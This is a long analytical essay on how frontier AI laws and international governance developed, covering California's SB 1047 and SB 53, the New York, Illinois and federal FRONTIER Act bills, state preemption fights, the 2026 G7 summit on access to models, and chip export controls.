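The No Robot Bosses Act fits more naturally into AI law because it regulates how employers use AI. It would stop employers from relying mainly on automated systems for decisions about workers, and would let workers opt out of automated management. A proposed moratorium on AI data centres goes much further, blocking construction until Congress passed laws that, among other things, ensured workers shared in the economic gains. All of these bills were still at the introductory stage in August.

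## How international discussions and earlier bills shape new laws

Most bills in Congress never become law, but lawmakers often reuse their text. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill released in June 2026, contains provisions from several earlier bipartisan bills, including one that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Frontier AI rules have developed in much the same way, although some began as company policies or summit pledges. The table traces three provisions through the main texts.

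| Text | Compute threshold | Safety framework | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 | No, but companies had to report test results to the government | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | 10^26, and $100 million in training costs | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (2024–25) | 10^25 | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | Yes | Added in July 2025, then removed |
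| New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | 10^26 | Yes | In the first version, then removed |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | 10^26 | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

### The compute threshold

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the same day the G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code and two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

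By the time Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, California's legislators had already used its main computing threshold in SB 1047. SB 53 kept that threshold but dropped SB 1047's test of training costs. New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act then used the same threshold.

SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all use the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which also appears in the 2023 US executive order on AI. The shared wording is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because developers train models mostly with floating-point arithmetic and separate drafters would probably not all have thought to add integers. The EU AI Act counts only floating-point operations.

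American lawmakers kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, which covers chatbots, but dropped the lower threshold for biological tools such as those for designing proteins, apparently without much debate. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model, would have exceeded the lower threshold, but no biological model that Epoch AI found comes close to 10^26.

### The safety framework

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. The British government then asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and in the Seoul commitments of 2024 companies jointly promised to publish safety frameworks. By the time the European Code and the state laws made this a duty, the largest companies already had frameworks. CSIS cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that compared several of them with the European Code and found that they largely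 matched.

In the Seoul text, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The American statutes do not include this commitment. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden the release of high-risk models, but legislators removed that ban. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it decides whether to release a model, but does not specify when it must withhold one. The European Code, however, forbids signatories from proceeding with a model if they find its risk unacceptable.

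### Outside evaluation

SB 1047 would have required outside audits. When its author, state senator Scott Wiener, tried again with SB 53, he initially left that requirement out. Legislators added one in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's bill required audits from the start, and CSIS reports that the requirement met fierce opposition before legislators removed it.

The same argument took place in Europe, where companies complained that the Code went further than the AI Act by requiring outside evaluators. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The requirement stayed in the Code, with its two exceptions.

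Illinois also kept the audit requirement. Three factors plausibly contributed, though their influence is not documented. Anthropic had announced Mythos by the time the legislature voted in spring 2026. Large developers already had to publish frameworks in California, so an auditor would have something to check. The 2028 start date may also have made the audit easier to accept.

Virginia's law only orders a study of independent verification organisations (IVOs), although earlier versions of the bill would have licensed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This account is more exact than that of CSIS, which describes the state as having enacted the IVO model. Two months after Virginia's law passed, the idea appeared in the Great American AI Act, which would have required every large frontier developer to hire an IVO. The FRONTIER Act limits that duty to very large developers.

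### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047 went further than any later state law. It would have required companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers were. Developers would have needed the ability to promptly shut down a model, along with every copy and modified version under their control. Experts told CSIS that even firm supporters of AI safety in Europe would have thought the bill too burdensome at the time.

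In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for not accounting for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

This explanation fits badly with Newsom's decision a year later to sign SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Legislators had removed a provision that would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, which might have answered his objection. Newsom could reply that a disclosure law creates less false security because it doesn't imply that the state has made a model safe. But the bigger difference between the two bills is how much they require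 of companies, and OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he commissioned a group of experts to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came out in June 2025. It recommended transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Until then, SB 53 had mostly concerned whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener rewrote it in July to add the safety framework, and said the changes followed the report's recommendations.

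None of the newer state bills that CSIS compared requires a shutdown capability. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would serve part of the same purpose, but an official would decide when to use them, and the bill does not require companies to build a shutdown mechanism in advance. After its September 2026 pause, OpenAI nevertheless set up a halt system close to what SB 1047 would have required two years earlier.

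### Did the rules spread from Europe?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules abroad the "Brussels effect". A company that must meet strict European rules often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere. It may then want its own government to impose them on its competitors. Foreign lawmakers also have a finished text to copy.

CSIS thinks the American and European texts on frontier AI probably developed side by side instead, between late 2023 and 2025, because the same companies, experts and campaigners worked on all of them. Bengio supported SB 1047 and began work on the European Code shortly after the veto. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups.

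Some experts have contributed to more than one of these efforts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, has 13 authors, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, and Marta Ziosi, who helped lead the drafting of the European Code. Some campaign groups have also worked on both state and federal proposals. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and Economic Security Project Action, all of which had sponsored SB 1047 themselves or through their Californian affiliates.

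A list of shared names shows only that ideas could have travelled this way. Better evidence would include the order in which provisions appeared, copied wording, and statements from the drafters.

The timing suggests that compute thresholds, safety frameworks and audit requirements did not originate in Europe. Biden's executive order came more than five weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and CSIS says the negotiators used the order's compute threshold as a benchmark, so in that case the US influenced the EU. Companies wrote safety frameworks before any government required them. California's SB 1047 included an audit requirement before the first draft of the European Code of Practice appeared in November 2024.

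The wording of the laws supports the same conclusion, with one possible exception. SB 1047 would have given companies 72 hours to report an incident, whereas SB 53 gives them 15 days. Fifteen days is also the longest reporting deadline in the European Code, and the AI Act had already set the same deadline for serious incidents involving high-risk systems. California's drafters may have borrowed it from Europe, but 15 days is a common period in law. A committee memo citing the European rule would confirm that they did.

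People's statements about their own bills are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. Wiener credited the governor's experts, but an American politician gains nothing by crediting the EU. CSIS also has a stake in how much the state laws owe to Europe, because its report urges the federal government to build on them rather than dismiss them as imported European rules.

The CSIS explanation is therefore better for the American statutes. European law may still have had an effect through the companies. Once a developer has written a framework and hired evaluators for the Code, complying with a similar American rule takes little extra work, so the developer has less reason to oppose one. If that is right, companies that signed the Code should have become less opposed to American bills after mid-2025. OpenAI did, opposing SB 53 in 2025 but asking California to strengthen it in August 2026.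 However, the Hugging Face attack happened between those two dates and is a simpler explanation for the change.

### Why Britain has no frontier law

Neither theory easily explains why Britain still has no frontier AI statute as of December 2026. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, co-hosted the second, set up the first government institute to test frontier models and commissioned the scientific review that Bengio chairs. Its companies must follow EU rules when they sell into the EU. The Labour Party won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models.

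Expert advice and proximity to the EU are not enough to produce a law unless someone is also able to pass a bill. In California, one state senator introduced SB 1047, which failed, and then had a second bill signed into law, all in under two years. In the UK Parliament, the government controls most of the timetable, so a bill that ministers do not want rarely passes. Ministers also had less to gain from a bill because most of the companies it would regulate are American.

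### How companies shape bills

The simplest way for a company to influence a law is to adopt a practice that legislators later write into law, as happened with safety frameworks. Companies also propose rules directly. In July 2025, while California and New York were still working on their bills, Anthropic published a Frontier Model Transparency Framework addressed to legislators. It suggested covering companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. SB 53 had a $100 million revenue threshold for a time, and the FRONTIER Act counts a frontier developer as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The similar figures could be chance because they are round numbers, though measuring spending at all is less common.

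Companies can also get a bill changed after it is introduced. In August 2024, after Anthropic proposed amendments in a letter, California's legislators amended SB 1047 to remove a new state body that would have overseen frontier models. Most of the industry continued to oppose the bill.

A bill may resemble a company's proposal even if the company did not influence it. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. It called for "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, which took roughly that approach. The pages of the draft are time-stamped 9.26 am on 2 June (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Great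 American AI Act Discussion Draft*, 2026), so the sponsors are very unlikely to have copied a blueprint published that day. They may have heard the idea from OpenAI earlier, or both may have started from the California law.

Anthropic drafted its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only after convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act first and the company go to court afterwards. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it, The Next Web reported.

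On the whole, companies have been better at getting provisions removed than at getting new ones passed. CSIS finds that state bills tend to lose their most controversial parts and become more alike as they advance. It suggests that the milder final version of SB 53 set a standard that other states followed. But the industry does not always win. In Illinois, the bill that OpenAI supported to limit developers' liability stalled, while the audit requirement became law.

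### The fight over state laws

States may add stricter rules if a federal rule is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling. Federal proposals since 2025 have gradually moved from ceilings towards floors.

| Proposal | What states could no longer do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Enforce most laws that restrict or regulate AI | Ten years, later cut to five |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Enforce laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models | Three years |
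| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | The sponsors' summary gives no end date |
| SAFE AI Act (outline, November 2026) | Nothing, if their rules are stronger than the federal ones | – |

The moratorium offered the states no federal safety rules in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it.

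President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so his order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. The order had little visible effect on frontier AI bills. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that month, and Illinois followed in July 2026. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light federal law that would override the state laws.

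The Great American AI Act would impose federal safety duties on companies and, in exchange, preempt the states' own for three years. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, it was probably no coincidence that the draft appeared so soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

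The draft left state laws on how people use AI in place, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that development and use are hard to separate. If a state required chatbots to stop encouraging self-harm, and the only reliable way to comply was to retrain the model, a company could argue that the law regulates development and that the state can no longer enforce it.

The draft had critics on both sides. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. The Republican congressman Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The lawyer Charlie Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do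 more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

Seven weeks later, the sponsors narrowed the June draft's preemption of state law. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, sponsor Scott Peters credits researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, had worried about the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing its auditing rules and narrower preemption, in a statement on Capitol Releases. States would keep some role in enforcement, because their attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue for penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

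The sponsors dropped some good provisions from the June draft. It had protected whistleblowers across the AI industry, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act does not mention them. An employee could lose their job for reporting an incident to the Under Secretary. The June draft had also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, with special powers to pay technical experts more. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* found neither in the July bill, which gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary. The missing funding and pay powers matter more than usual because the bill would displace state law, and a weakly staffed federal office would replace state officials who already do the job.

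Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. If the preemption clause took effect immediately and a court read it as covering existing state laws, a company might have no legal duty to publish a framework for most of that year. It is uncertain whether a court would read it that way. The sponsors say the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but they write in their summary that it bars "new" obligations, which could mean that laws already in force survive.

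### Floor or ceiling?

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that federal law should set a ceiling on state regulation. He says that patchworks of state rules have been costly and confusing for other digital technologies in America, and that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the state rules.

The patchwork of frontier safety laws is quite small so far. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) shows that the California, New York and Illinois laws are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They differ on details, but a company can obey all three by following the strictest rule on each point. It would report incidents within 72 hours, write its framework in the detail New York requires and hire an auditor, as Illinois requires. Londono's argument would be much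 stronger if one state required something that another forbade, or if twenty more states passed laws with different definitions.

Unlike a floor, a federal ceiling could also stop states from fixing flaws in AI rules. In 2026 California found that its definition of an incident was too narrow, which the state can fix with an amendment. Under a ceiling, only Congress could fix such a flaw, and Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. The September letter to Senate leaders asked for a floor for this reason and warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

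A little-noticed compromise in SB 53 lets companies meet the state's reporting requirement by following a federal rule, if California's emergency office decides that the federal rule is at least as strict. This removes duplicate paperwork, which is the strongest argument for federal preemption, and leaves the state free to act if the federal rule turns out to be weak.

### Where the federal bills stand

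Kelley reported in August, in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. After the Hugging Face attack, he wanted the bill to include new language on containing models. Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders on 16 September (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The committee vote did not happen.

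On 19 November, the same day a competing plan came out, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks, and allow the government to stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, welcomed the room it leaves for her state's own laws, so support for state laws does not simply follow party lines. The three are still collecting comments on the text.

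Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. How much state law would remain in force will depend on the wording of the updated bill's preemption clause, as the trouble with the word "new" in the July version shows.

Neither plan is likely to become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The New York and Illinois laws take effect two days earlier. The next Congress will therefore be deciding whether to override three state laws that companies are already following, which is harder than blocking laws that have not yet taken effect.

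## Where states and blocs disagree

Any rules Congress writes will apply to companies whose models people use all over the world. Other governments have no vote on those rules and often want something else. The European Union wants the companies to have binding duties, while many developing countries care more about having access to the models. In June 2026, America's closest allies found that they could lose access to the strongest models overnight.

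### Should the law bind companies?

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding declaration that called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, according to The Week's *Paris AI Summit*. Vice-President J.D. Vance warned Europe in a speech there not to "strangle" AI with "overly precautionary" regulation. The British government, by contrast, said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little about national security.

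The governments' positions have since hardened into law in some places and not in others.

| Government | Binding rules for frontier developers | Official reason for the approach |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on general-purpose model providers | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights, with one set of rules across the EU |
| China | Ministerial rules for services open to the public | Promote development while protecting national security and the public interest |
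| South Korea | AI Basic Act, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Support the industry and build public trust |
| Japan | A 2025 law with no penalties | Become the easiest country in which to develop and use AI |
| Britain | No AI statute | Leave most AI to the regulators of each industry |
| United States (federal) | No AI safety statute; voluntary agreements and occasional use of export law | Make American AI the world's "gold standard" |

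The phrase "gold standard" comes from the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which Bertuzzi (2026) quotes in *AI takes centre stage at G7*. The plan also aims to have America's allies build on American technology.

South Korea's law requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks, which formally puts the country on the European side. But its maximum fine is much smaller than Europe's. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue would earn enough to cover the Korean fine in 21 seconds, compared with 11 days for the European one. Japan's ministers defend voluntary rules partly because such rules can change quickly. Hisayuki Fujii, the communications minister, told other G7 ministers in October that the Hiroshima process must respond nimbly to new risks, according to 春夏冬. A voluntary code is easier to rewrite than a statute, but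 companies can still ignore the new version.

The gap between the EU and the United States is narrower than the speeches in Paris suggested. California law already binds the largest American developers, regardless of the White House's view of regulation. The administration itself shut down two models in June with a letter it did not publish, whereas the AI Act gives companies a procedure and a right to reply. The EU has also softened its approach by simplifying its AI rules. CEPA's *From AI to Digital Tax, Europe and US Clash on Tech* attributes this partly to a wish to appease the United States, which was threatening tariffs, and partly to worries about competitiveness.

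### Which dangers come first?

Governments broadly agree on the worst dangers but differ over what to deal with first. The EU's Code of Practice, the American state laws, China's safety framework and the G7 ministers' October statement all include biological or chemical weapons and some form of loss of control.

The Trump administration has concentrated on hacking, and its June order selects models by their cyber capabilities alone. The EU puts much more weight on fundamental rights and, for example, bans some uses of AI outright. China's binding rules deal mainly with what chatbots tell the public. An essay in Lawfare that supports part of Vance's argument treats this control as a danger in itself, because Chinese regulators require models to follow the official political line, whereas American law does not require models to favour a regime. The distinction is fair, but a 2025 executive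 order tells US agencies to buy only models that are "ideologically neutral", which leaves officials to judge neutrality. That order applies only to government purchases, while the Chinese rules cover every public chatbot.

For many developing countries, the more immediate danger is being left out of international AI governance. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by a United Nations advisory body, found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven prominent international initiatives in the field.

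India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and called it the AI Impact Summit. Safety was one of seven themes, which also included skills, science and the sharing of computing resources. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the closing declaration, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. It came with a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which aims to make chips, data and models affordable outside the few countries that have most of them. Governments could sign the declaration more easily than a safety text because they had to give up very little. India's domestic AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, have the same emphasis. They include the principle "innovation over restraint" and recommend relying on existing laws for now.

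The argument for putting access first is that delay also harms people. Suppose an AI tool that reads X-rays would save 2,000 lives a year in a country with few radiologists. If safety rules abroad delay it by a year, those people die, while the protection against a rare catastrophe is spread over the whole world. A supporter of the rules could answer that an engineered pandemic would reach that country too, and that its hospitals would cope worse than Germany's. Both are right, but the two aims conflict less often than people in the debate suggest, and mainly over the strongest general-purpose models. Training a clinic's X-ray tool does not take 10^26 operations, so strict duties above that level would not apply to it.

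CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, argued that while Western governments were drafting principles, Beijing was working with partner countries to build AI systems on Chinese technology. It urged the United States to offer its own education, tools and infrastructure. A government that depends on Chinese systems has a reason to side with China when countries negotiate rules, whatever it thinks of the risks.

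### The Evian summit

The US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two strongest models on 12 June 2026, three days before G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains. The timing was awkward for the EU, which was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and critical minerals. Bertuzzi reports that European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe". The Commission accepted that powerful models might justify restrictions, but didn't want the restrictions to discriminate against allies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Dublin on his way to the summit that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Associated Press, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026).

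Being shut out also put defenders at a practical disadvantage. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that no European bank had Mythos as of 16 June. If criminals can download an open-weight equivalent ten months after Mythos's release, a bank that waits five months for access loses half the time it had to repair its software before then.

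At the opening dinner, delegates talked with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Rose and colleagues based this account on three unnamed diplomats, one of whom said the partners could be countries or companies.

Whether the trusted partners were countries or companies would have made a large difference. If Germany were a trusted partner, every German hospital could use the models, but so could a criminal with a German passport. If the partners were companies, the US government would decide which foreign banks to protect, and a bank outside the scheme would be at a disadvantage against its competitors. Another problem, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, is that the scheme would rank America's allies by how much access each one had.

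On 17 June the leaders spent more than two hours at lunch with about a dozen technology executives, five of them from American companies. A source told CNBC that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for cooperation on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and for excluding China. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a coalition led by the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing" and analyse risks impartially, as PYMNTS reports in *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Such standards would probably not be accepted globally if China had no part in writing them.

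The executives also told the leaders to hurry. *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* reports that Hassabis spoke of three to five years, while Amodei thought models would be better than humans at everything within one or two.

Nobody seems to have confronted Trump about the ban. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said it "wasn't addressed head-on" and came up only as a question about supply chains. But according to AIChief's *World Leaders Want American AI, But Not Its US Kill Switch*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Emmanuel Macron of France and Narendra Modi of India both voiced fears at the summit of suddenly losing access to American AI. Both accounts could be true if the leaders described the danger without mentioning the ban.

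Mensch was also the sharpest critic of American-led standards. He told Politico, in *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), that the surest way to become unassailable in other countries is "by owning the standards and enforcing them". He runs Mistral, a competitor to the American developers, so he has an interest in this argument, but it is a good one. If the agreed test for hacking skill used classified American data, Mistral might need an American agency's approval to sell in France. But a standard that left out the United States, which has most of the leading developers, would have little effect on the most dangerous models.

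The leaders' nine joint statements were much more modest, and none was specifically about frontier AI. The relevant paragraph, in the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*, asks finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks with supervisors and technology companies, including its effects on productivity and jobs. It also asks the G7's cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate" and identify best practices. The paragraph doesn't mention access, testing models before release or biological weapons. The statement does call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy.

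Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement. Brazil and India, which also attended as guests, are missing from its list of supporters.

The leaders explored common principles on access but could not agree on a declaration (DPA, *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*, 2026). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, tried to persuade the Americans that access was in their own interest because the two sides' "financial systems are interconnected" (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). A successful attack on a German bank could hurt American banks. Macron announced a plan for a "platform" on which several democracies would set common standards, and ministers would meet in September to complete the work (Macron, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026).

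### Trusted partners since June

The scheme lost its immediate purpose on 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the ban. In mid-July, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still described it only as a reported initiative, and no partner list or terms seem to have been published since. Macron's platform has also made little progress. The G7 digital ministers issued their statement on frontier models in October rather than September. According to 春夏冬, it stresses the G7's "unique role" in coordinating like-minded countries on the security of these models but does not set up an access scheme.

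At some point the Trump administration asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give Britain's AI Security Institute their new models before release. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called this a big win for Britain. It was a win, but it only restored an arrangement that the companies had accepted at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the US government could make the same request again. Without a written agreement, even a trusted partner whose institute has a record of finding faults in American models can lose access to them.

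Other governments have responded by trying to depend less on the United States. In June, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies, and in October it renewed its AI security partnership with Britain (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). The European Commission has proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies, along with very large computing centres it calls gigafactories. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said the episode had proved that sovereignty "was never abstract".

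Some forms of sovereignty are much easier to achieve than others. A European data centre running an open-weight model would have kept working on 12 June, and the model would have been good enough for most office tasks. It would not have replaced Mythos, because no open model was as good at finding flaws. A European model of that quality would need a frontier developer, which would probably still train it on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. Bitter concludes that the other G7 members intend to pursue independence and cooperation at the same time. That is sensible, since independence will take years, but a government that funds a second-best national model will have less money to defend its hospitals.

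### Open weights and chips

The US and Chinese governments both favour open-weight models, for their own reasons. The US AI Action Plan encourages American ones, and the administration's August framework exempts them from review. Chinese companies publish the best open models, and their government presents this as sharing technology with the world. Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* treats China's offer of open cooperation as a form of soft power that also helps Chinese developers. The other G7 members mostly agree about the benefits of open models. The G7 digital ministers' declaration of May 2026 linked openness with innovation, research and wider access, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. None of the major powers is eager to be the first to restrict open weights, because doing so would drive customers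 to a rival's models.

The United States and China disagree over access to the chips developers need to build generative AI models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. China rejects such restrictions in principle. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and using unilateral measures to disrupt supply chains.

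American policy on selling AI chips to China has shifted. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, an older and weaker chip, then allowed sales again. Gizmodo cites a Financial Times finding that black-market demand in China for the stronger B200 fell noticeably after sales resumed. Smuggled chips come without Nvidia's technical support, so buyers apparently preferred a weaker chip they could own legally. Supporters of sales can argue that this reduces smuggling and keeps Chinese companies dependent on an American supplier. Opponents can reply that legal chips also add to China's computing power, perhaps in far larger numbers than smugglers could supply. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, argued in May against giving China access to Nvidia's most advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, called AI policy "particularly difficult" because the government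 has to win a race and manage security at once (Axios, *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, 2026).

Chip controls also had a large gap because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies ("BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...", Morrison Foerster, November 2026). Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad at all, according to unnamed sources in "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (The Business Times, November 2026).

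Chip controls are less effective against distillation, because training a model on a stronger model's outputs may take relatively little computing. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials reportedly defended the method as a standard technique in talks in July, and one American official said the US government saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed (Reuters, November 2026, "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..."). American companies routinely use distillation, but on their own models, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from distilling their models to build competitors.

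The administration's wider aim is for as much of the world's AI as possible to run on American models and hardware, according to White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, quoted in Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Controls on China can serve that aim, but the June ban damaged it, because a foreign customer who has lost access to a model overnight has good reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve.

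The mistrust over chips also makes any future agreement on AI risk harder to verify. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation. A security feature that lets inspectors check limits on training would look to Beijing very much like such a backdoor.

### Who writes the international rules?

No international body can order a company to withhold a model. Existing and proposed bodies differ in who belongs to them and whether their decisions could ever be binding.

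| Body or proposal | Members | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition | Democracies, without China | None so far | Proposed at Evian in June 2026 |
| G7 | Seven countries; the EU also attends | None | Active; a high-level group on frontier AI is only an option |
| Technology stability board | Undecided; Canada has raised it with G7 and G20 countries | None so far | Proposed in September 2026 |
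| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | None; it assesses evidence | General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | None | Sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed the founding agreement | Its agreement concerns the organisation, not companies' models | Agreement signed in Shanghai in July 2026 |
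| Council of Europe convention | Open to European and other states; signatories include the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and the US | Binds states that ratify it | Open for signature since September 2024; not in force at the start of 2026 |
| Convention proposed by British MPs | None so far | Would depend on its text | Recommended for 2027 |

A coalition of democracies would have the easiest time agreeing on security, because its members already share intelligence and buy one another's technology. It could also include nearly all the leading closed developers. Bitter points out that leaving China out weakens any claim to speak for the world. Excluding China, the most important rival, would also make it hard to agree on a pause. A coalition is better suited to sharing defensive tools and test results than to negotiating a pause.

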